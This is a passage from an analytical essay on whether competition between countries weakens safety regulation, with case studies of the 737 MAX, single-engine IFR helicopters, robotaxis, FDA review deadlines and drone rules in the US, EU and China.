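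EASA then did its own review rather than rely on the American findings. About 20 of its experts spent some 20 months on the aircraft, testing failures themselves in flight and in simulation. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) records that some wiring to the tail had never met the rules on physical separation, although Boeing and the FAA had maintained that the certification was compliant. EASA also raised the time Boeing had allowed for pilots to notice an autopilot failure near the ground from half a second to one second, and banned a type of high-precision approach.

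The hardware fixes were the same in the United States and Europe. EASA (2020) stated that American and European aircraft would have no technical differences. This matches the table's prediction for cases where a second version is expensive.

EASA suggested a third source of sensor data to resolve conflicts between the existing two, but the FAA opposed the idea, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021). Boeing agreed to develop an improved system, build it into the MAX 10 from the start and add it to aircraft already in service. The FAA certified the MAX 10 with an enhanced system in October 2026, and as Ryan reports, existing MAX aircraft must have upgrades by October 2029. Congress had also tightened certification by law in 2020, so foreign regulators do not deserve all the credit, but they pressed for a safety feature that the FAA had resisted and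 that American passengers will now get.

Foreign regulators have been slow to regain trust in FAA certification. EASA validated the first 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canadian and European regulators were still checking the MAX 10 six weeks after the FAA certified it. Canada expected to finish in early 2027. The wait has a direct commercial cost because Boeing's launch customer is a Canadian airline.

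Both readings are right, but about different years. EASA validated the original aircraft without spotting the problem, and later complained in its report that nobody had adequately presented MCAS to it as new or critical. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had progressively reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Ky promised a more independent role. EASA had accepted the weak American finding because of reciprocal trust, and withdrew that trust only after two crashes.

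The threat of refusal should be more credible now than it was in 2012, when Boeing applied for approval. Europe's threat may also be partly commercial, because Europe is home to Boeing's main competitor and strict treatment of a Boeing aircraft can help European industry as well as passengers. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for Canada's insistence on its own checks.

### Services that stay at home

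A robotaxi ride in Phoenix never crosses a border, so no foreign regulator has to validate the service, and an Arizona official who accepts weak evidence does not risk having the approval refused abroad. The car may be exported, but permission to run the service is local. The same is true of a drone that delivers parcels in one city. A company can run such a service in a country with lax rules for years without needing a strict regulator's approval.

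Riders don't move abroad, so a strict country with enough of them can keep its standard, but there is also little reason to expect other countries to copy it.

### When rules converge downwards

A large market can draw other countries towards its rules whether those rules are strict or lax. In the last row of the table, the strict country buys a tenth of the aircraft and the manufacturer leaves its market. The government can then go without air taxis or drop the enclosure requirement. If several small countries in that position drop it, their rules will converge downwards on those of the large market.

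Shared certificates can have the same result. If two countries agree to accept each other's approvals without review, a manufacturer can apply to whichever requires less, much as a shipowner can choose which country's flag to register under. The weaker authority then in effect sets the standard for both. Countries that keep the right to refuse a certificate avoid this problem, but their approvals take longer, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

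A large country with strict rules can also repeal them. In the starting case, passengers in the other countries had fireproof battery enclosures only because the strict country required them. If it drops the requirement, the manufacturer will leave the enclosure out of all 100 aircraft, and those passengers will lose the protection even though their own governments have changed nothing.

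## The argument that domestic politics drives the changes, and that looser rules can be safer

The race to the bottom and the California effect both explain a country's rule changes as responses to other countries' rules. According to a third view, manufacturers, legislators and officials already wanted to relax the rules, for money or out of conviction, and foreign competition gave them a respectable reason to do it. People who take this view often add that looser rules may save lives, because strict rules can keep out equipment that is safer than what people use now. The two claims are independent, since a government could loosen a rule for purely domestic reasons and the change could still cause deaths.

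### A rival as a justification

James Owens, once acting head of NHTSA, is now chief legal and policy officer of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Owens, 2025) describes the American system as more open to early development than those of other countries, many of which have held the technology back with slow type approval. Owens warns that once foreign standards and a UN regulation exist, investment could move to places where companies know what the law requires. Owens's proposed response includes removing outdated equipment requirements.

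A company like Nuro would want those requirements gone even if no other country made driverless cars, because each one can force a redesign or an application for an exemption. If China approves cars quickly, the argument is that America must keep up, and if the UN writes a careful standard, the argument is that America must offer companies the same certainty. Since the comparison with other countries supports the same request in both cases, it is probably not the reason for the request. But Owens also asks for federal requirements on how well the cars drive, which would add to American rules.

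Domestic and foreign causes can also combine. Suppose nine legislators vote on lifting a cap on driverless cars. Four would lift it whatever happens abroad, four are opposed, and the ninth votes to lift it only because China has just approved a large fleet. The cap is lifted, and it would have stayed without China's approval, even though four of the five votes for lifting it did not depend on that approval. If six legislators had wanted to lift the cap anyway, China's approval would not have changed the result, but all six might still have mentioned it in their speeches.

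The domestic explanation is most plausible where a regulator loosened a standard without evident foreign competition, as the FAA did with small helicopters.

### Helicopters and the one-in-a-billion rule

Helicopter pilots mostly fly by looking out of the window. To fly through cloud legally, they need an instrument rating, a clearance from air traffic control and a helicopter certified for instrument flight. A pilot who strays into cloud without the equipment or the practice can quickly lose track of which way is up, and a pilot who descends to stay below the cloud may hit a hill.

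The FAA used to certify single-engine helicopters for instrument flight fairly routinely, and the US Army bought 102 of them in 1993, according to Vertiflite (2015), a helicopter society's magazine. Another magazine, Vertical, reported in 2015 that the FAA ended this by changing its guidance on how to show compliance, without changing the regulation itself. The regulation required equipment on single-engine helicopters only to minimise the hazards of a probable failure, while equipment on multi-engine helicopters had to prevent them. In 1999 the FAA defined an "extremely improbable" failure as one that occurs less than once in a billion flight hours (10^-9), the figure for airliners. In 2001 it classed losing the attitude, airspeed or altitude reading in cloud, or getting a dangerously wrong one, as catastrophic, so each of these failures had to meet that figure. (Vertical Aviation International's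 *The Return of Single-Engine IFR Helicopters* dates the 2001 change to 2003.) Manufacturers could in theory propose another way to show compliance, but challenging FAA guidance is slow and expensive.

Two independent attitude indicators, which show whether the aircraft is level, will at best both fail about once in 1 million to 10 million hours. Greater reliability requires a third. If each indicator fails once in 1,000 hours and the failures are unrelated, the chance that two fail in the same hour is one in a million, and the chance that three do is one in a billion. Each extra system adds cost and weight, which matter most in a small helicopter. According to AIN's *Many Obstacles Prevent Single-Engine IFR Helo Cert* (2021), the FAA approved no new single-engine helicopter for instrument flight until July 2019.

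Four trade associations argued against the guidance in 2015. They counted 194 accidents worldwide from 2001 to 2013 in which a single-engine helicopter flew into cloud by mistake or hit the ground while avoiding bad weather. The accidents killed 326 people, and none of the helicopters was certified for instrument flight.

A rough calculation shows why the associations thought the trade worthwhile. Suppose small helicopters flew 500,000 hours a year on instruments, and each of the three kinds of instrument failure happened once in a million hours and always caused a crash. That would mean 1.5 crashes a year, compared with the roughly 15 weather accidents a year that the associations counted. The looser figure would reduce crashes overall if it prevented more than one in ten of those accidents.

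Whether it would have done so is much less certain. The count begins in 2001, so it cannot show that these accidents were rarer before the guidance changed. The associations also found 54 similar accidents in multi-engine helicopters, most of them equipped for instrument flight. Only seven of those flights were operating under instrument rules, according to Rotor & Wing International's *Momentum Builds for US Single-Engine IFR Certification*. In 24 of the 47 US weather accidents that Vertical examined, the pilot held a helicopter instrument rating.

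Many of these pilots had the rating but little or no experience flying in real cloud. The guidance may be part of the reason, because flight schools had no affordable certified helicopter in which to teach this. But some FAA staff doubted that owners would pay to keep pilots in practice, and one operator feared that the new equipment would "make people braver than they ought to be".

### The safety continuum

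The FAA changed course because of a principle it calls the safety continuum. Under this principle, rigour should vary with an aircraft's size, complexity and use, and with how much risk the public accepts in that kind of flying, so an airliner gets the most scrutiny and a private two-seater much less. In its 2014 doctrine, the FAA warned that "too much rigor can prove to be an equal threat" to safety. According to slides on drone certification from the FAA's aircraft certification service, this is because safety improvements fail to reach the fleet and compliance uses money that could have paid for other improvements.

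The principle combines a judgement about what the public will tolerate with a prediction of how many people will die. People may accept a higher crash rate in private aircraft than in airliners, which could justify a lower standard even if nobody became safer. The claim that a looser rule saves lives depends on the prediction, and is strongest where equipment failures cause few of the accidents, as in small aeroplanes. The FAA had already relaxed its figure for these to one in a million or one in 10 million.

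In March 2017 the FAA proposed the same approach for small helicopters, in a draft of *Safety Continuum for Part 27 Normal Category Rotorcraft Systems and Equipment*:

| Helicopter | Highest accepted rate for a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| Piston engine, up to five people | 1 in 1 million flight hours |
| One turbine engine, up to five people and 4,000 lb | 1 in 10 million |
| One turbine engine, larger | 1 in 100 million |
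| Two turbine engines | 1 in 1 billion |

The draft still barred any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The FAA issued the final policy that June, and the industry was disappointed. Hirschberg, writing for one of the four associations in *IFR Saves Lives*, said the policy gave "no significant relief". The table helps to explain why. A helicopter such as the Bell 407, which air ambulances use, falls in the third row, and two attitude indicators cannot meet the requirement of one in 100 million either.

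The new policy was only partly responsible for the approvals that followed. Leonardo's TH-119, the first approved in two decades, met the 1999 standard without waivers, and Leonardo paid for certification because the US Navy wanted a training helicopter. Bell's 407GXi, approved a month later, relied on the new classes, and the FAA also let Bell use a single hydraulic system. In exchange, 16 pilots flew the helicopter on instruments with the hydraulics switched off, most of them for well over an hour, according to Vertiflite (2019).

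Pauletti's presentation for EASA, *Single Engine IFR Certification* (2025), listed only one further FAA approval, in February 2025. Vertical Aviation International's *US helicopter industry enjoys record safe year in 2024* (2025) reported that the American helicopter industry had its lowest fatal accident rate in 25 years in 2024. Only two new types had been approved by then, so the 2017 policy can hardly be the main cause.

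The helicopter case is good evidence that strict proof requirements can keep useful equipment out of helicopters, but much weaker evidence about lives saved. It is also good evidence that domestic pressure is enough to change a standard, because the associations argued from accidents and equipment costs, and there was no earlier foreign approval to match.

EASA is now drafting its own terms for single-engine instrument flight, after America loosened its rules. Europe may be following because it has learned something rather than because it is competing, though the dates alone fit either explanation. Pauletti notes that operators have not said how they would use the helicopters, which would be odd if they were pressing Europe to keep up, and lists better-trained pilots among the expected benefits.

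The FAA was discussing the continuum by 2006, well before governments competed over air taxis. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the agency's willingness to accept a looser standard than one in a billion for these aircraft to that older practice.

### RAND's case for launching early

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, argued against waiting for perfect driverless cars because 35,200 people had died on American roads the previous year. His argument for haste does not depend on foreign competition. The best-known calculation in favour of a less demanding rule came the following year from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to estimate the harm from waiting. They compared a policy that lets consumers have driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until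 they are 75% or 90% safer.

Nobody knew how fast people would adopt the cars or how fast the cars would improve, so the researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Over 30 years, waiting did not save lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over 15 years, the early launch saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them.

A simpler calculation shows where such results come from. Suppose a country has 400,000 road deaths a decade. If it launches driverless cars early, they do 10% of the driving in the first decade, 40% in the second and 80% in the third, and they are 10%, 50% and 90% safer than human drivers in those decades. If it waits a decade, the cars start out 75% safer and reach 90% a decade later, but they still start with 10% of the driving.

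| Deaths prevented | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early launch | 4,000 | 80,000 | 288,000 | 372,000 |
| Wait a decade | 0 | 30,000 | 144,000 | 174,000 |
| Early launch, cars never improve | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 52,000 |
| Early launch, then a ten-year ban after a scandal | 4,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 34,000 |

Nearly all the benefit of launching early comes from the cars spreading sooner and improving as they spread, not from their being 10% safer at the start. If they began 10% more dangerous than human drivers, the early launch would still prevent 364,000 deaths. The reasoning would therefore justify releasing cars that kill more people than human drivers do, as long as they improved later. The people who died in the first decade would not be the ones who benefited in the third. The last two rows show that waiting is better if the cars stop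 improving or a bad crash turns the public against them.

### What the fleets can show

No company ran a driverless taxi service for the public in 2017, but by June 2025, according to Owens, one developer's cars had driven about 70 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers would cause about 0.9 deaths on average over that distance, so an equally deadly driverless fleet would have about a 40% chance of covering it without a death. Showing that driverless cars are 10% less deadly than human drivers would take roughly 20 billion miles.

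Injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they can show sooner whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published comparisons over tens of millions of miles in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar roads. This supports the premise that the cars can be safer than human drivers. It does not test Kalra and Groves's forecast, because they modelled cars that consumers own, whereas a robotaxi company maintains its cars and chooses where they drive. If robotaxis really are several times safer than human drivers, a rule requiring a 75% improvement might have led to few additional deaths, because the cars could have met it.

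### Why the advantage has to be shown

An average can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars covering the same distance would kill 60 and 30. Total deaths fall by 10%, which passes the early-launch test, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%. The average human driver is a weak standard. Owens notes that at least 45% of American road deaths in 2020 involved speeding, alcohol or an unworn seat belt. A car slightly better than average could therefore still be worse than a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit. A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, unlike a human driver's mistake.

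After the FAA relaxed its reliability figures for small aeroplanes, manufacturers could fit digital displays known as glass cockpits, but these did not bring the fall in deaths that investigators had expected. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, compared light aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. Those with glass cockpits had 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, against 0.43 for those with conventional instruments, according to Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*. The gap may partly reflect how people flew them, because the glass-cockpit accidents more often involved a lone pilot and bad weather, according to AVweb's *NTSB: No Evidence Glass Cockpits Improve Safety*.

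Bell's helicopter is a better precedent for a looser rule. The FAA accepted less of its usual proof in exchange for evidence from pilots who flew the aircraft with the failure in question. For driverless cars, much of the equivalent evidence can come only from the road, which supports starting with a small fleet and requiring full crash reports. A government that uses Kalra and Groves to justify an early launch while cutting crash reporting makes it harder to find out whether the cars are improving. Most of the lives saved in Kalra and Groves's estimates depend on the assumption that they are.

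## How to tell the three explanations apart

Suppose one country approves an air taxi and another relaxes its own rules a year later. Someone who believes in a race to the bottom will say the approval caused the change. Someone who thinks export markets keep standards high will expect the second country to tighten its rules again once its manufacturers try to sell abroad. Someone who looks to domestic politics will say those manufacturers had wanted the change for years. Another example of a government loosening a rule after a rival acts therefore does little to show which explanation is right. It is more useful to ask what else should be true if each explanation is correct.

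### Where the positions part

The three explanations differ on whether foreign approvals cause domestic changes at all, and whether those changes lower the safety that regulators require. They also differ on whether the country that approves systems faster is laxer and stays that way, and whether accidents and export markets lead regulators to tighten rules again.

| | Race to the bottom | Competition protects or raises standards | Domestic politics |
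|---|---|---|---|
| Do foreign approvals cause domestic changes? | Yes, the rule would otherwise have stayed as it was | Yes, but they mostly speed up decisions or draw rules towards those of a large, strict market | Rarely, because the change was coming anyway and the rival only supplied a justification |
| Do the changes lower the safety required? | Yes, through a lower level or weaker proof | No, at least for products that cross borders | Often on paper, though deaths may stay the same or fall |
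| Is the faster country laxer, and does it stay so? | Yes, and it may loosen again when others catch up | Perhaps at first, but it tightens in order to export | No fixed pattern, since it depends on that country's own politics |
| Do accidents and export markets pull rules back up? | Weakly or late, because whoever tightens first loses business | Yes, and export markets can do it before anyone crashes | Accidents do if they cause a scandal at home, but export markets matter little |

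A regulatory race and domestic politics would leave much the same public record, with a looser rule and speeches about a foreign rival. To tell them apart, a historian has to find out what officials intended before the rival acted. Foreign governments matter in both the race and export-market explanations, but a race would loosen the rule, whereas export markets would tighten it.

### Four tests for a rule change

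The simplest test is whether the change came after the foreign approval. The relevant date is when officials first put the change in writing, because a rule can take years to go from draft to law. If a country published its draft in 2022, a foreign approval in 2023 did not prompt it, even if the final rule appeared in 2026. The test can miss real influence, however. In a study of labour rights, *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) note that governments may respond in advance to changes they expect abroad. For example, a minister who knows that a rival country will certify an aircraft next spring can loosen the rule this autumn.

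A rule change that follows a rival's approval may still have been planned for domestic reasons. Earlier drafts, industry petitions, bills and budget requests can show this, as the trade associations' campaign did for single-engine helicopters. Foreign influence remains possible, because a rival's approval can speed up a plan or make it more drastic.

The race to the bottom predicts changes in two of the five dimensions of a standard: a lower safety level or weaker proof requirements. A change in speed, exemptions or reporting is weaker evidence for it.

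The last test is whether the rival's rule moved in the same direction. If the rival is tightening while the home government loosens, the home government may still fear the rival's head start, but the two are not pushing each other to lower standards as in the two-regulator game. If both are loosening, the changes may have a common cause. For example, better sensors could lead two regulators to relax the same requirement in the same year without either responding to the other.

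Suppose country A requires three battery fire tests for each air-taxi design. Country B certifies its first air taxi in March 2024, and in June A publishes a draft rule that accepts computer simulation instead of any fire test. The timing fits a race. But in 2022 A's regulator had already proposed cutting the three tests to one, because the second and third rarely revealed anything new. B's approval can therefore explain only the loss of the last test. Dropping that test weakens the proof of safety A requires, which is the kind of change critics fear. If B meanwhile starts to require two fire tests, A's rule will be laxer than that of the country it was supposedly trying to match.

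### What researchers found in other fields

Political scientists and economists have looked for races in environmental and labour rules, where they have data on many governments over many years. Most of them estimate some version of this equation:

own stringency = δ × (weighted average of rivals' stringency) + effects of income, politics and so on

δ measures how much a government's rules respond to its rivals' rules. If δ is zero, governments ignore their rivals. If it is positive, they move in the same direction as their rivals, which could be toward stricter or looser rules. δ is hard to estimate because the rivals are also responding to the home government. Researchers try to get around this by using characteristics of the rivals, such as income and population density, that should affect the rivals' rules but have no direct effect on the home government's.

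Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, applied this method to American states from 1985 to 2000. The federal government writes the main laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, but states do most of the inspecting and punishing, so a state can be lenient without changing the written rules. Konisky counted inspections and enforcement actions per regulated facility. In a race to the bottom, a state would inspect less when its rivals inspect less, but would not react when they inspect more. States clearly reacted to both decreases and increases by their rivals.

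Konisky then tested whether there was a race among the most vulnerable states that did not show up in the average. A companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), compared states that had small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, or industries that could easily move, with the rest. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and only modestly. In several cases, the only states that reacted were those that should have been least vulnerable according to the theory. Yet in a survey that Konisky cites, almost half of senior state environmental officials thought that enforcement was an important factor in where companies put new facilities.

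Other studies of American states disagree. As Konisky recounts, Woods found in 2006 that states cut back enforcement of mining rules when they enforced more than their competitors, but did not increase it when they enforced less, which is the pattern a race predicts. Fredriksson and Millimet found nearly the opposite when they looked at industry spending on pollution control. States reacted to competitors that started out stricter and ignored those that started out laxer. The later study by Konisky and Woods found the pattern a race predicts, and found it was stronger for surface mining under Republican presidents. This makes it harder to treat competition and domestic politics as rival explanations, because the president's party seems to affect how hard states compete.

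Labour rights offer a test between countries rather than states. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, studied an index of rights to unionise, bargain and strike in 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. They gave larger economies more weight as rivals, reasoning that governments competing for foreign investment watch them most closely. They estimated that if every other country's score fell by one point, a country would lower its own by 0.41 points. A one-standard-deviation fall in other countries' scores was associated with a fall of about 3.8% in a country's own score.

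A δ of 0.41 implies a limited race. If something other than competition lowered every country's score by one point, countries' reactions to each other would lower scores by another 0.41 points, then by 0.41 of that, and so on, for a total fall of about 1.7 points. Standards would end up lower than they would without competition, but they would not keep falling.

The effect was clearer in how governments enforced labour law than in the laws themselves, which suggests that a country can compete by weakening enforcement without changing its laws. The journal version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries and finds the strongest effect among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

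The 2011 result depends heavily on whether the model includes a separate adjustment for each year, which researchers often add so that a worldwide recession does not look like countries imitating each other. When Davies and Vadlamannati added it, δ changed from 0.41 to about −5.8. They argue that the adjustment causes this reversal because each country's own score is left out of its rivals' average. If three equally weighted countries score 10, 20 and 30, their rivals' averages are 25, 20 and 15, so the strictest country faces the laxest rivals even if no country has reacted to another. This is a good reason to distrust the negative figure, but the steady time trend they used instead cannot remove a sudden shock that hits many countries at once, so the positive figure may partly reflect such shocks.

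Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used a design closer to what the theory claims. They looked only at cases where rivals' labour practices had worsened on average, and counted countries as rivals if they exported similar products, giving larger exporters more weight. In a dataset of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, the estimated effect was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. In another, of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, it was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither differs meaningfully from zero. They also tried many alternative versions, and found weak support for a race in only one, which sorted exports into ten very broad categories.

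The two labour studies can both be right, since one mainly covers competition for investment and the other covers competition for export sales. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi say their result might not extend to investment or to competition within a country's home market. Neither study measures competition for prestige or for a head start, which officials usually cite when they talk about robotaxis.

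Standards would also not fall if they were already as low as they could go. In *Trade Competition and Pollution Standards* (1999), Gareth Porter argued that industrialising countries with weak pollution controls were more likely to be "stuck at the bottom", each afraid to tighten before the others, than to be racing there. If fear of competitors holds governments back, countries should improve their standards when their rivals do. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for something similar in labour practices and found no sign of it.

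Some American states provide better evidence of such a chill because they have written it into law. Their "no more stringent" laws bar state agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) used the dates and breadth of these laws to study their spread and found that economic competition between states drove it. A similar law for drones or driverless cars would be much easier to date than a regulator's quiet decision not to write a rule.

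### Medicines approved against a deadline

The closest precedent in safety regulation is the approval of new drugs. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared when new medicines reached patients in Britain and the United States, and popularised the complaint that America had a "drug lag". Critics said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was keeping useful treatments from patients who could have had them in Europe. Air-taxi companies now make much the same complaint about foreign approvals.

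In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their applications, and the agency committed to target dates for decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the reform combined extra staff with deadlines. In 1997 Congress cut the standard target to 10 months and kept six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics said at the time that the fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it supervised. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

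The foreign comparison was only one source of pressure. AIDS activists had protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because people were dying while they waited for drugs, and manufacturers wanted quicker decisions for their own reasons. The reform did not change the legal standard of proof for new drugs. By the tests above, it looks like a change in speed with a strong domestic cause, but that does not show that it did no harm to safety.

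In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether FDA review deadlines affected drug safety. They used the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the last weeks before them. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times, and they were also more likely to receive a serious new warning.

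Hurried review seems to explain the problems better than the difficulty of the drugs does. If difficult drugs used up all the available time and would have had more problems anyway, drugs that overran their deadlines should have done at least as badly. But KFF Health News reports that drugs given extra time and scrutiny had fewer problems. Some of the late drugs may have been delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, which weakens this evidence.

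FDA staff disputed the finding, writing to the journal that they could not reproduce it from the agency's own records. The two sides also disagreed about how to classify some of the drugs. Because safety withdrawals are rare, reclassifying a few drugs could substantially change the 5.5 figure, which had a published range of 1.3 to 27.8. The study is reasonable evidence that a deadline can weaken a review while the rules stay the same, but poor evidence of how much. It does not address whether Europe's earlier approvals caused the deadlines.

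### What three histories can prove

Small drones, air taxis and robotaxis provide far less data than 48 states over 16 years, and no statistical method can estimate δ from three histories. If competition lowers safety standards for one new technology in three, three independent histories would still all show no weakening about 30% of the time. These three are not independent either, because some of the same governments and officials appear in more than one of them. People already describe all three as races, so they provide little evidence about machines that governments regulated without such talk.

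Case histories can, however, disprove sweeping claims. If a government tightens a safety rule while its rival moves ahead, then competition does not always lower standards. We would know that it sometimes does if a regulator dropped a useful test and gave a foreign approval as the reason in its own documents. Such documents can also show a regulator's motives, which can't be inferred from Konisky's inspection counts.

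The histories cannot show what a government would have done if its rival had never approved anything. The government's earlier plans are the best available evidence of that, but governments often drop or change plans for reasons unrelated to a rival. The accident record of a small new fleet also cannot show that a relaxed rule was safe, so a historian writing in 2026 has to judge most of these rules by what they require and what proof regulators accepted.

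## Small drones: what the rules did after companies went abroad to test

Amazon's dispute with the FAA is probably the best-known case of a company testing an autonomous machine abroad because its own government was slow to approve it. The FAA issued the relevant rule in 2016, so enough time has passed to check its effects.

### Amazon and the rule of 2016

In 2007 the FAA announced that flying a drone for business required its specific approval, which almost nobody could get. Hobbyists carried on under voluntary guidelines from 1981, so a man could photograph his own roof for fun but could not sell the picture to an estate agent. An FAA committee had recommended rules for small commercial drones by 2009. According to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, Congress first told the agency to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012. The deadline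 was September 2015, but the same law allowed exemptions in the meantime. The FAA granted the first ones in September 2014 to film and television companies, whose licensed pilots had to keep the drones in sight over closed sets.

Amazon announced in 2013 that it wanted to deliver parcels by drone, and in July 2014 it asked the FAA for permission to test outdoors near Seattle. That December it warned the agency that it would move more of its research abroad. When the FAA approved one of Amazon's drones in March 2015, the company's vice-president Paul Misener told a Senate subcommittee that the design was already obsolete, and that no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two. By then Amazon was testing in British Columbia, close to the American border. In April, a few weeks after the hearing, the FAA gave it a broader permission that covered new designs, as long as the drones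 stayed in sight and below 400 feet.

The complaint probably sped up that one permission, but it had much less effect on the general rule, known as Part 107, which the FAA finished in June 2016. Part 107 let businesses fly drones without asking permission first. The drone had to weigh less than 55 pounds, stay below 400 feet, remain within the operator's sight and give way to every other aircraft, and the operator had to pass a knowledge test. The FAA's February 2015 draft had proposed a ceiling of 500 feet, so the final height limit was stricter. The agency also added waivers for flying out of sight, but it excluded flights carrying other people's goods for payment, which covered much of what a delivery company would want to do.

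A month later the British government agreed to let Amazon test flights beyond the operator's sight and let one person control several drones. Part 107 prohibited both without a waiver. Amazon made its first delivery to a British customer that December, near Cambridge. Zipline, a California company, had started flying blood to Rwandan hospitals two months earlier.

Testing abroad therefore changed the content of the American rule very little. The waivers may have been partly a concession to companies like Amazon, though roof inspectors and film crews had asked for flexibility too. The rule may have come out sooner because of the testing, but it still came nearly nine months after the deadline Congress had set before Amazon announced its drone plans.

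Companies' threat to leave also looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Amazon cut much of its British drone team in 2021, after the FAA had certified it as an air carrier. Britain's early permission brought the country some tests and a lot of publicity, but no lasting delivery industry.

### Hobby drones, where the rules got stricter

Cheap camera drones reached millions of people in the 2010s, and governments responded mostly by adding requirements. The FAA began requiring drone registration in December 2015. A federal court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017 because Congress had barred the agency from regulating model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement later that year.

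The FAA then issued the Remote ID rule in January 2021. It requires a drone in flight to broadcast its identity, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. FAA officials told auditors that its purpose is to let police trace operators. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a study of whether pilots of crewed aircraft could use the signal to avoid drones. Some beacons had enough range, but others that also met the FAA's standard reached only a fraction as far. Remote ID should deter some reckless flying by making it easier to punish, but it does little directly to prevent collisions.

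At the end of 2020, the European Union replaced its members' separate rules with common ones that sort flights by risk. In the "open" category, a drone of less than 25 kg can fly without prior permission if it stays below 120 metres and within the operator's sight. Riskier flights, including most beyond the operator's sight, fall into the "specific" category, where the operator assesses the risk and a national authority usually has to approve the operation. Flights about as dangerous as crewed ones, such as those carrying passengers, fall into the "certified" category, which has requirements like those for crewed aircraft.

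China had required owners to register drones since 2017. Its first national regulation on drone flight, issued jointly by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, took effect in January 2024. A mandatory product standard followed that June. Its requirements include remote identification, a drop test and an electronic fence that keeps the drone out of prohibited areas, and drones that fail the standard cannot lawfully be sold.

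| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest drone under the ordinary rules | 55 lb (25 kg) | 25 kg | 25 kg |
| Usual height limit | 400 ft (122 m) | 120 m | 120 m |
| Hobbyist must register | Above 250 g | From 250 g, or with a camera | Any weight |
| Drone must broadcast its identity | From September 2023 | From January 2024 | New models from June 2024 |

China has tightened its rules further since then. Since January 2026, a revised public-order law has allowed police to detain people for unauthorised flights. Two more mandatory standards took effect in May 2026, and one of them, on registration and activation, prevents a new drone from flying until its owner has registered it. A revised civil aviation law with airworthiness duties for drone makers followed in July. China made these changes while promoting drones and air taxis, which it calls the low-altitude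 economy, as a national industry.

The three sets of limits are very similar, and they converged by becoming stricter. A shared fear is a more plausible explanation than competition for firms, since a government trying to attract drone makers would be unlikely to start by making their customers register. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed the runway at London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day, and every aviation authority had reason to worry about a similar closure.

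There is little sign of a market-access effect either, even though the Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones and could in principle build them all to the strictest rule. In January 2025 DJI removed the block that kept its drones in the United States out of restricted zones and replaced it with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. Its drones in China still need a working geofence. The Chinese rule has not spread because a software setting separates the two versions.

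### The rule for flying out of sight

Delivery companies still wanted a general permission to fly beyond the operator's sight. The FAA began work on one in June 2021 with an advisory committee whose members included Amazon's drone division and Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent. The committee reported in March 2022. In May 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to publish a proposal by September of that year, and the agency published it almost eleven months late.

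Foreign competition entered the official record in June 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on drones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives its purpose as continued American leadership in developing, selling and exporting them. The order gave the FAA 30 days to propose a rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight and 240 days, until 1 February 2026, to publish a final one (White House, 2025). The FAA had already written the proposal and recently sent it for White House review, according to a law firm's alert on the order, *New Drone Executive Orders Seek to Bolster US Innovation and Airspace Security*. The order therefore cannot have prompted the rule, though it could speed up the paperwork and perhaps the final decisions.

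The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, a month after the order's first deadline. The public had 60 days to comment, and the FAA (2025) refused requests for more time. The agency seems to have been under pressure, and its refusal is harder to defend because the document is 647 pages long.

On 28 January 2026, four days before the President's deadline for the final rule, the agency reopened the comment period for two weeks, only for questions about how drones and crewed aircraft should avoid each other. This meant it could no longer meet the deadline. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, blames the delay on the dispute over which aircraft gives way. A 43-day government shutdown the previous autumn may also have contributed.

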